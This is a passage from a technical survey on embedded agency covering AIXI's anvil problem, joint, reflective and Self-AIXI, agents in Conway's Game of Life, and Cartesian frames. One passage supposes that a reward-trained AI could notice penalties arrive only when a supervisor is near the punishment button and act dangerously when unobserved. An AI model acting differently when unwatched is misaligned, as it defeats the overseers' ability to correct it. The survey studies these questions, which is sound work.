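Bensinger argues that a program in which AIXI's percepts stop will always be longer than some rival. After producing a long and varied stream of percepts, the program needs an extra rule to stop, and nothing in AIXI's past supports that rule. A commenter, Cyan, had the opposite intuition, that once AIXI has learned physics, a hypothesis in which its experiences survive the destruction of its computer needs extra bits to make that computer an exception to physical law. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every useful hypothesis has to single out the computer anyway, to specify where AIXI's percepts come from.

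Nobody in the exchange calculated the lengths of any actual programs, and the answer could vary with the reference machine. Later work on death in universal agents partly supports each side. AIXI's formula can represent death as missing probability, but AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying shrinks towards zero while it survives.

Two of the commenters proposed thought experiments meant to give AIXI evidence before it makes a fatal mistake. In itaibn0's, AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. When one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there, so it could learn to protect the rest. In dankane's, AIXI notices a computer whose outputs always match its own. It makes a trivial change to the computer, sees the effects of its actions change, and concludes that it acts on the world only through this machine.

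Bensinger found the second story reasonable but said that AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool and be less careful with it than with itself. AIXI would also not expect any change unlike those it had already experienced. Dankane answered that AIXI would have enough reason to be careful, because losing the tool would leave it unable to influence its rewards. Bensinger had already conceded to Cyan that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually arrive at one.

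### Hutter's comparison with humans

Hutter believes the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to Cole Wyeth, who reported their conversation in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. He argues that an agent with a camera can watch its own actions, just as a person writing can see their own hand holding the pen. The agent can then model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores those actions. Wyeth has also reported Hutter's argument that people have historically believed in souls separate from their bodies and have mostly managed well.

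But people have other protections. They feel pain, and people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Cyan remarked that without parental supervision, Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed. The human case suggests that a dualist can survive with pain, instincts and help from others, but it doesn't show that dualist reasoning is safe by itself.

Designers could give AIXI similar protections by lowering its reward whenever it approached something dangerous. Bensinger raises three difficulties with this:

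- AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, and might correctly predict that they would overlook an unfamiliar threat.
- A few small penalties would not deter it if it suspected that a large reward lay at the bottom of a cliff.
- It might notice that the penalties come only when someone is near the punishment button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.

Xia suggests larger penalties, but Bensinger thinks they might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. Avoiding the penalties might then dominate everything AIXI did.

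Wyeth found that part of the disagreement with Hutter came from an ambiguity in AIXI's definition. The formula specifies what AIXI does after histories it could produce itself, but not what it does if someone has interfered with its actions. If engineers attach a probe that sometimes turns the robot right when its program has chosen left, the history in the usual extension of AIXI records a right turn. AIXI then carries on as if a less skilled player had made that move, and it never learns that the probe changes its choices.

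Wyeth's alternative recalculates what AIXI would have chosen at every past step and ignores the recorded actions. If its camera shows a right turn where it would have chosen left, it can learn that the world sometimes changes its moves. Wyeth proved that

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

On the left, the alternative agent $\pi_{\text{off}}$ acts in environment $\mu$ while the interference $f$ alters its actions. On the right, ordinary AIXI, $\pi$, acts in an environment $\mu_f$ that makes the same alterations. The expected rewards are equal, so the agent can treat interference as part of the environment it has to learn. If the interference is computable, AIXI's environment class contains $\mu_f$.

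This is a real advance on the claim that AIXI cannot understand damage, but it does not prove that the agent will leave the anvil alone. Wyeth argues informally that it would, because engineers would first expose the agent to harmless interference, and it would infer from this that a falling anvil might interfere permanently. The theorem also assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices perfectly, while a real machine could only approximate them.

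### An ideal that nobody has to build

AIXI's defenders can also say that an ideal doesn't have to be buildable. Physicists learn from frictionless planes, and AIXI may explain learning and planning even if no world could contain it. Soares considered a version of this reply that keeps AIXI outside the world and uses it as a standard for scoring the agents inside. He answered that the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure also assumes an agent separate from its environment, so it doesn't apply directly to an embodied one.

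Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI's unlimited size removes some of the problems they want to explain. They accept that a theoretical model doesn't have to run. They imagine a programmer who complains that a model is too slow to use and a theorist who replies that its purpose is to explain something, and they side with the theorist. We can learn from AIXI about agents that approximately update their beliefs over an adequate set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has to solve problems of a different kind, such as reasoning about itself.

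This answer is persuasive where the idealisation removes the subject of study. A frictionless plane is useful for studying gravity but not brakes. Similarly, AIXI can still be a good theory of learning through a fixed interface while explaining little about self-modification.

Xia finally argues that a flaw is not much of a flaw "if it's impossible to do better". Bensinger proposes an alternative that would combine a hypothesis about the physical world with a bridge hypothesis about which physical events correspond to the agent's percepts and thoughts. An agent with such hypotheses could consider the possibility that an anvil would end its experiences. Bensinger admits that the proposal is informal and might have worse flaws.

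A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the essay that preceded the dialogue, thought that updateless decision theory might already have solved the problem. That theory treats a decision as a logical fact about what an algorithm outputs. Logical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. An agent could similarly reason about the physical consequences of its algorithm's output. But this doesn't defend AIXI, because it would replace AIXI's way of choosing.

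### Computational dualism

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) objects instead that what software does depends on the machine that interprets it. Bennett writes this as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world in which the software pursues its goals. Success depends on $f_2(f_1)$, so a claim about how well $f_1$ performs is subjective unless it specifies the interpreter. This objection doesn't depend on the anvil problem or on what AIXI can represent. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind in a hardware body "computational dualism" and compares the interpreter to Descartes's pineal gland.

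Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI can do very badly on an intelligence measure based on a different reference machine. That proof concerns the machine that determines the lengths of programs, and therefore AIXI's initial beliefs, not the chip that runs the agent. Two chips that correctly run the same program give the same policy, and the Legg–Hutter measure scores the policy, which corresponds to $f_2(f_1)$. The step from reference machines to hardware depends on the three functions, which Bennett describes as a very informal analogy.

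The objection is stronger when the hardware doesn't run the program exactly as written, as with Thompson's evolved circuit. A modeller then has to include the hardware when describing the agent.

Bennett's alternative discards the division between agent and environment and describes thinking as a change in the state of the environment. A finite "abstraction layer" specifies which facts the system can express. Learning means finding a rule that fits known examples and also works on a larger task. Bennett prefers the weakest rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the simplest, as AIXI does. If two rules fit the examples, one that allows eight complete statements is weaker than one that allows only two.

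Bennett reports a proof that no preference between rules allows more efficient learning from examples than a preference for weak ones, and experiments in which weak rules generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. This approach removes the choice of reference machine, but a modeller has to choose the layer instead, and the proof assumes that every task the layer can express is equally likely.

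### What each side has proved

Critics have proved that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class, and Botworld shows that AIXI*tl* can lose to a much simpler program when the world runs both. But the critics have not proved that AIXI would destroy itself, or that an agent with bridge hypotheses would do better overall. Wyeth and Hutter observe that people usually assume such failures without proving them. Their own negative result is about a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions as well as its percepts, and it holds only if an adversary chooses the actions.

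AIXI's defenders can prove that it predicts almost as well as any of its hypotheses, even when none of them is true. AIXI's learning guarantee follows from a lower limit on the mixture's probability, and that limit holds for every hypothesis, true or false. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total prediction error exceeds that hypothesis's total error by at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI can predict about as well as any computable predictor without assuming that the world is computable.

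They also point out that no such result exists for AIXI's actions, since the known optimality results all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Their answer to whether AIXI acts well without that assumption is "We don't know." Hutter is confident that AIXI would learn to protect its hardware, but this is not a proven result either.

The separation is thus fatal to the claim that AIXI sets an upper limit for every machine that is part of its world. Whether an AIXI-like agent with ordinary training would behave sensibly in a world it is part of is an open question.

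## Can a universal agent predict its own actions along with the world?

AIXI's universal mixture assigns probabilities to percepts and takes actions as given, so none of its hypotheses describes where its actions come from. Several researchers have tried to fix this by letting the agent learn about its own behaviour too. In the most direct versions, each hypothesis describes a whole universe as a single process that generates both actions and percepts.

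### One distribution over the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which applies one universal distribution $\rho$ to the full sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and so predicts the agent's next action in the same way as the next percept. To plan, it still needs the probability of a percept given an action, which it gets by division:

$$\rho(e \mid ha) = \frac{\rho(hae)}{\rho(ha)}$$

The division is always defined because the universal distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, even one the agent would never produce. Joint AIXI then works backwards from the last step, as AIXI does.

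The agent's own action now changes its beliefs. If $\lambda$ is a universe, its weight after the agent acts is

$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In the rich one it takes action 1 with probability 0.9, and in the poor one with probability 0.1. If it takes action 1, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the rich universe before any percept arrives, whereas AIXI's odds would stay even.

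This shift can make the agent choose badly. In the table, action 0 brings 0.2 more than action 1 in both universes.

| | Reward if rich | Reward if poor | Value for AIXI | Value for joint AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 |

Joint AIXI takes action 1 because taking it would be evidence that the agent is in a rich universe. This is evidential decision theory, the approach that uses Jeffrey's formula, applied one action at a time. Whether the choice is a mistake depends on why the action and the rich universe are correlated. If the correlation is an accident of the prior, the agent gives up 0.2 and gains nothing. But if another agent running the same program decides how rich the world is, the action carries real information about the world, which AIXI would ignore.

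But Joint AIXI uses this evidence inconsistently. When it predicts the current percept, it accounts for its current action but not for the later actions it already plans to take, which would also be evidence.

### A world that copies the agent

Including actions in the predictions also weakens AIXI's learning guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment in which actions and rewards are bits, and each reward equals the agent's latest action. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, fifty drops below it would reduce the probability of the whole reward sequence to less than 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and further drops would push it towards zero. AIXI's own mixture can't fail like this, because the probability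 it gives the sequence is always at least the initial weight of this environment.

The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting some bits of a sequence when the rest follow no learnable pattern. The troublesome action sequences are uncomputable.

The model falls short because it is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can sum to less than 1. Suppose it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.02. The missing 0.38 is the probability that the sequence ends there. Dividing both probabilities by their sum, 0.62, raises the correct reward's probability to about 0.97. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, called normalisation, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the agent does. So in the copying environment, even the uncorrected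 model's probability for the wrong reward approaches 0, but the model keeps giving some probability to there being no next reward.

They think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but have not settled the question. Wyeth adds that progress in algorithmic information theory could strengthen the results considerably.

The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI would choose actions to maximise expected reward, and might never produce one of these sequences. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about its actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

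They also describe a compromise in which the agent first extracts an environment from each universe, then updates the weights of these environments on percepts alone. The resulting mixture gives every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so its probability for the copied rewards can't shrink to zero. In some of the extracted environments, actions still count as evidence, but these environments gain weight only if they predict percepts well.

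### An oracle for programs that consult it

Joint AIXI's learning problem is unrealizable because none of its hypotheses produces its actions. Adding more powerful hypotheses doesn't solve this by itself. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. If an agent uses an oracle that answers questions about ordinary programs, the agent is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle can't answer questions about the agent. A stronger oracle could, but it couldn't answer questions about an agent that used the stronger oracle.

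In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution using reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than some number $p$.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a "liar" program to explain why self-prediction doesn't lead to a contradiction. The program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program always outputs 0 if the oracle always says yes, and always outputs 1 if it always says no. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer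 is permissible. If the program had asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70% of the time.

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The agent can use the same oracle to combine these environments into a universal mixture and to choose between actions. Suppose two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6, asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random too.

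Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI is at the same level of computability as its environments, so an environment in its class can contain other agents of the same kind. Its learning problem is therefore realizable, and its actions need not be treated as an adversary's.

This solves a problem that game theorists had studied since Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the other player's real strategy a positive probability. Suppose each of two players considers a list of strategies the other might use and works out the best response. If player 1's best response is missing from player 2's list, player 2 can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best response to one that is missing from player 1's list.

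Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to construct a list of strategies that needs no further additions. It contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for every reasonable set of initial weights on the list. In a known game repeated forever, players who start with such weights converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game still converge to one if they use Thompson sampling.

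The strategies are also limit-computable, so a program can approximate them as closely as one likes, though there may be no way to know how close an approximation is. The oracle can be limit-computable too, so a program could in principle produce better and better approximations of reflective AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's exact actions, by contrast, aren't limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

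### Learning what one will do next

Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, but it doesn't try to predict its own actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does. It has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which represents its beliefs about its own behaviour. It then chooses the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h, a')$$

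Here $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a'$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI searches for the best action at every future step, while Self-AIXI searches only at the present one. As Self-AIXI learns to predict that it will improve its later choices too, planning one step ahead should gradually become as good as planning two steps ahead, then further ahead.

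A variant of the two-door problem shows how this can go wrong. The left door now gives 0.55. Before each two-step round, the right door is set, with equal probability, to give either 1 both times or 0 both times. The value of the first step depends on what the agent expects to do at the second.

| Expected second choice | Right door first | Left door first |
|---|---|---|
| The better door | 1.275 | 1.10 |
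| Either door at random | 1.025 | 1.075 |
| Always the left door | 1.05 | 1.10 |

If the agent at first expects to choose at random, it opens the left door. At the second step it opens the left door again, because 0.55 is more than the right door's average of 0.5. Over many rounds it may conclude that it always opens the left door. This prediction is correct, but it keeps the agent at 1.10 per round when it could get 1.275. The agent would get 1.275 if it instead inferred from the same behaviour that it always picks the door with the higher expected reward.

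Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's optimal behaviour under two main assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have since used reflective oracles to construct suitable classes of policies. The second assumption limits how much worse the agent's predicted behaviour can be than the best behaviour after actions it wouldn't normally take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable classes meet this condition, perhaps with a few exotic exceptions.

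*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best policy. Cole Wyeth reached a similar conclusion about Self-AIXI, without a full proof, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a follow-up to the work on joint AIXI.

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy only from its actions and its beliefs about the environment only from its percepts, so taking action 1 could never make it believe it was in a richer world.

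### Agents that expect copies of themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* returns to a single set of beliefs about whole universes, and uses oracles to ensure that those beliefs include the agent's own universe. It proves that such an agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts become accurate on the histories it actually produces.

The paper also identifies what makes these agents different. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like a Cartesian one. Any difference comes from a dependence between the two, which the paper measures as

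$$S = \log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the weight of a universe that combines policy $\pi$ with environment $\nu$, and the denominator is what that weight would be if the two were independent. Suppose a program for an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe that contains this agent and an unrelated one of the same length takes about 2,000 bits, but describing a universe with two copies of the agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives the second universe far more weight. The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by their length, always contains such dependence between policy and environment, and that $S$ can be arbitrarily large, whatever the reference machine. However, a large $S$ doesn't guarantee better predictions.

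This dependence can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players repeat the game but care only about the current round. Suppose a player believes with probability $\beta$ that the other is an exact copy, and thinks an unrelated player would cooperate with probability $c$. The two actions are worth

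$$\text{cooperate: } 2\beta + 2(1-\beta)c \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-\beta)c$$

The terms with $c$ are the same, so cooperating is better when $\beta$ is above one half.

Suppose two copies of an agent play each other, and each starts with a belief of 0.25 that the other is a copy. They always make the same move, and each matching move raises this belief, because an unrelated player might have moved differently.

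| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated player defects every time | Belief that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Cooperate |

From the third round on, both cooperate. The result depends on the prior. If 40% of unrelated players always defected, the belief would never get above 0.46 and the copies would defect forever.

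A Cartesian agent can also cooperate if one of its hypotheses is an environment in which its action causes the other player to do the same, so cooperation alone doesn't show that an agent is reasoning about itself as part of the world. The Cartesian agent's calculation is similar, but its hypothesis is false because neither player's move affects the other's. The hypothesis that the other player is a copy also has a better-justified prior, since two identical agents take little more to describe than one.

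The paper's main results for several agents show that they converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match its experience. In repeated games where players see every move and know their own payoffs, the behaviour of agents that share the same mixture approaches a stronger "embedded equilibrium", in which they agree on what would follow if one of them acted differently.

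The guarantee is much weaker in more general settings, where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. The paper proves that in these settings any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, an agent may never test its belief that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous. Evidential reasoning can make this worse, because an embedded agent may avoid a harmless action if it thinks that taking it would be a sign of living in a bad universe.

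The paper constructs its agents in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the universal mixture's own predictions. When a program never produces an answer, a reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, while the inductor leaves it out. With the inductor, however, all agents must have the same prior and can ask only a limited number of questions before each action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future. The paper still proves a similar convergence result for agents that look further ahead as time passes.

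Both constructions require all agents to use the same oracle, whose answers already determine what each agent will predict about the others. Separately built machines would have no shared oracle, and the paper leaves open how they could reach consistent predictions without one.

### What the four designs keep

The table compares the designs on the five benefits of separation.

| Benefit | Joint AIXI | Reflective AIXI | Self-AIXI | Embedded universal agents |
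|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined alternatives | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, because their beliefs give every action some probability |
| A solvable optimum | Kept, but for evidential values | Kept, and easier to approximate | Weakened: one-step planning may never reach it | Kept with reflective oracles, otherwise approached over time |
| Beliefs unmoved by one's own choice | Lost | Kept | Kept for beliefs about the environment | Given up deliberately |
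| Comparable agents | Kept | Kept if all use the same oracle | Kept | Weakened: a new agent also changes the universe to be learned |
| Learning guarantees | Proved only for deterministic environments, after normalisation | Kept, and extended to worlds with similar agents | Kept for predictions if its own policy is in its class | Kept for predictions of actions and percepts |

Reflective AIXI keeps more of the Cartesian assumptions than the other agents. It fully assumes free choice but gives up part of the private state assumption, since its environment may contain a program that predicts the agent by consulting the same oracle. Joint AIXI and the embedded universal agents drop half of the free choice assumption. They treat their choices as evidence, but when they plan, they still compare all possible actions as if they could take any of them.

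All four designs keep the fixed interface, turn-taking, free computation and the single lasting agent. The embedded universal agents can consider universes that end, ending the agent too. But in the convergence theorems, the real universe always consists of an environment and a fixed policy, so the environment cannot overwrite the agent's program, whereas it can in Orseau and Ring's model of space-time embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open how an agent could safely modify its own algorithm or goals.

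## Can the boundary be found inside a larger world?

Reflective AIXI and similar agents still start with a fixed interface. A more radical approach is to start with a world that follows its own rules and then examine whether some part of it can count as an agent.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, is a convenient test case. It is an endless grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every tick, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A large enough pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so the grid could contain a program that learns and plans.

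### An agent as a string of bits

In the space-time embedded intelligence of Orseau and Ring, programmers write an initial string of at most $l$ bits into the world. From then on, the world's own rules compute everything, including what becomes of the string. The best string is

$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

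Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, $\rho$ is the programmers' belief about how the world will change that content, $u$ is the utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight. The formula contains no actions or percepts, and it has a maximum only at the start, whereas AIXI's has one at every step. It needs no limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computing the agent can do. The limit $l$ keeps the best initial string from being infinitely long, but the agent may grow past $l$ later.

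Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a square of cells in Life that contains a pattern called the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at each tick while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. Suppose a bare heart lasts 100 ticks if no glider arrives and 10 if one does. A heart surrounded by machinery that deflects gliders lasts 80 ticks either way, because the machinery eventually breaks down. If a glider arrives half the time, the bare heart lasts 55 ticks on average, so the programmers should choose the protected one.

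Nothing keeps the agent inside its original square, so its core may move elsewhere, and the line between agent and environment may soon blur or disappear. After that, $\pi_t$ may just be a window onto whichever part of the world determines the utility.

An agent inside the world changes it by calculating, so a complete forecast of the agent's effects would have to include the effects of making the forecast. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring each string on what the world would do with it. The highest-scoring string includes reasoning about itself only as far as that improves its score. But then only the programmers make free choices, not the agent, and the programmers are also part of the world.

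This approach also rules out a strong learning guarantee. A world that contains the agent's code can reward one program differently from all others. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no agent can eventually do as well as all others in every environment.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. A simple case supports their doubt. A 2 × 2 block of live cells never changes if nothing touches it. If the heart is such a block and the rest of the grid is empty, the block gets the highest possible score without learning or deciding anything.

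In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objects that the programmers have to supply $\rho$ in advance. The definition therefore explains little about how an agent could learn what kind of world it is in.

More demanding goals might exclude trivial winners like the block. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* asks whether someone who controls only a small region of the initial grid could bring about a chosen later state of the game. It proposes that any pattern that achieved this would essentially be an AI. Even if this is true, it does not settle where such an AI would end and the rest of the grid begin.

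### When a patch of cells has a policy

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a condition under which the usual division between agent and environment reappears. They consider worlds that are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, and local, meaning the same rule everywhere determines each cell's next state from only a finite neighbourhood. They use Conway's Game of Life, which has both properties, to show that such worlds exist, but they do not suggest programming agents in it.

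In a local world, influence takes time to travel. The state of a 10 × 10 patch of the Game of Life after one tick depends only on the patch and the 44 cells that touch it. After $k$ ticks, it can depend on $(10+2k)^2 - 10^2$ surrounding cells, which is 300 cells for five ticks and 800 for ten.

An embedded automaton consists of internal cells $\Theta$, input cells $X$ and output cells $Y$. If the input cells contain $x$ and the internal cells contain $\theta$, the automaton's next internal state and its output are

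$$\theta' = u(x;\theta), \qquad y = \pi(x;\theta)$$

The world may need several ticks to carry out one such update. The condition is that, for some number of ticks $k$,

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

where $b^k(\Theta)$ is the set of surrounding cells whose present contents help determine the internal state $k$ ticks later. In other words, the surroundings can act on the automaton only through its inputs.

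Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable MDP. The contents of the input cells are the policy's observations, the contents of the output cells are its actions, and the state of the whole grid is the environment's hidden state. The main step of the proof is that if no other cells affect the internal state after $k$ ticks, that state is a function of $x$ and $\theta$ alone, so the world's own rule determines the automaton's update rule.

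The condition fails when something can reach the internal cells without passing through the intended inputs. Suppose a designer wants a 10 × 10 automaton to read a row of ten cells along one side, and each update takes one tick. The other 34 neighbouring cells can also change its internal state, so a glider arriving from behind bypasses the interface, as radio waves did in Layzell's circuits. If an update takes five ticks, up to 290 unintended cells can interfere. A protective wall might stop gliders in practice, but the condition must hold in every possible state of the world, including those where the wall has a hole.

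The designer can fix this by counting all the surrounding cells as inputs. The glider from behind is then part of an observation, even if it wipes the automaton's memory. This closes the channel, but the automaton's state is no longer private, and any patch of the grid, even an empty one, now satisfies the condition. The proposition therefore shows how to describe a patch as a policy once someone has chosen the cells, but it does not identify which patches contain an agent.

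The automaton also has to stay in the same cells, but a glider moves into cells that had been part of its surroundings, as Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) note in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They counted every possible arrangement of the cells near a glider and found that the glider survives the next tick in only about 0.13% of them. The cells its survival depends on also change as it moves.

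The condition restricts only how the outside can affect the automaton. The automaton's internal cells can still affect their neighbours without using the output cells, much as the can robot's chip warms the room. The recovered environment allows for this because its hidden state is the whole grid, including the automaton. Replacing one automaton with a different one therefore changes the hidden state as well as the policy, so two different automata never face exactly the same environment.

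AIXI has more computing power than any environment it considers, but here the world always has more than the agent. A patch of 100 two-state cells has $2^{100}$ possible states, a large but finite number. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that every embedded automaton is limited to finitely many states and is therefore incapable of some behaviour.

They also replace reward with an objective called interactivity, which measures how much shorter the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour becomes when it is given the agent's past behaviour as input. If the program is 1,000 bits long without the past and 200 bits long with it, interactivity is 800 bits. Endless repetition scores low because its program is short even without the past. Random behaviour also scores low, because knowing the past hardly shortens the program.

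Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning falls short of the maximum. No program can compute these lengths in general, so their experiments compared the prediction errors of a learner with those of a copy that had stopped learning. Deep networks made only of linear layers kept adapting, while standard nonlinear networks did not. But the networks observed only their own actions, with no outside world, so the experiments do not test whether the recovered boundary is useful.

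### Rain, sun and an umbrella

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) leaves out the physical mechanism and starts from a set $W$ of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function $A \times E \to W$ that assigns a world to each pair. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper with the same title, describe this as a generalised decision matrix.

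Suppose an agent can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The table also includes two conditional options, which are not available at first.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

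An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where the fact is false. It controls the fact if it can do both. With only the first two rows, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because it has one in every world in one row and in no world in the other.

An agent observes a fact if it can make any of its choices depend on that fact. This means that for any two options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the fact is true and the same result as the second when it is false. With two rows, the agent can't observe rain because it has no option equivalent to "carry if it rains, otherwise leave".

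Adding the third row provides that option, so the agent can now ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. But it doesn't control this match, because no row contains only mismatches and so it can't prevent the match. It still doesn't observe rain either, because it can't choose to leave the umbrella behind when it rains and carry it when it's sunny. The fourth row adds this choice, which lets the agent both control the match and observe rain.

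| Rows available | The agent controls | The agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| First two | Whether it has an umbrella | Nothing |
| First three | Whether it has an umbrella | Nothing |
| All four | Whether it has an umbrella, and whether the umbrella matches the weather | Whether it rains |

This definition of observation is stricter than the everyday one. A person who carries an umbrella only when it rains must have noticed the rain, but the definition requires them to be able to follow every plan that depends on whether it is raining, including pointless ones.

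Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then need an option that leaves the umbrella behind if it has the umbrella and carries it if it doesn't, and no world could result from that option.

A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, since it cannot guarantee that it will have an umbrella. It can still ensure that it carries one if no meteor strikes. By the definition, it also observes whether the meteor strikes, because its choice makes no difference in that column, even though it is never born if the meteor does strike.

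### Several agents in the same worlds

The four umbrella worlds can be divided into agent and environment in other ways, and here too an observer chooses the boundary. If the agent's only options are the two conditional rows, it controls whether the umbrella matches the weather but not whether it has an umbrella. If the rows and columns swap places, the weather becomes the agent and controls whether it rains.

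What the agent controls also depends on how much detail the worlds record. Suppose they record only whether the person gets wet, which happens only in the rain without an umbrella. With the first two rows, carrying the umbrella ensures staying dry, but neither option ensures getting wet, so the agent no longer controls anything.

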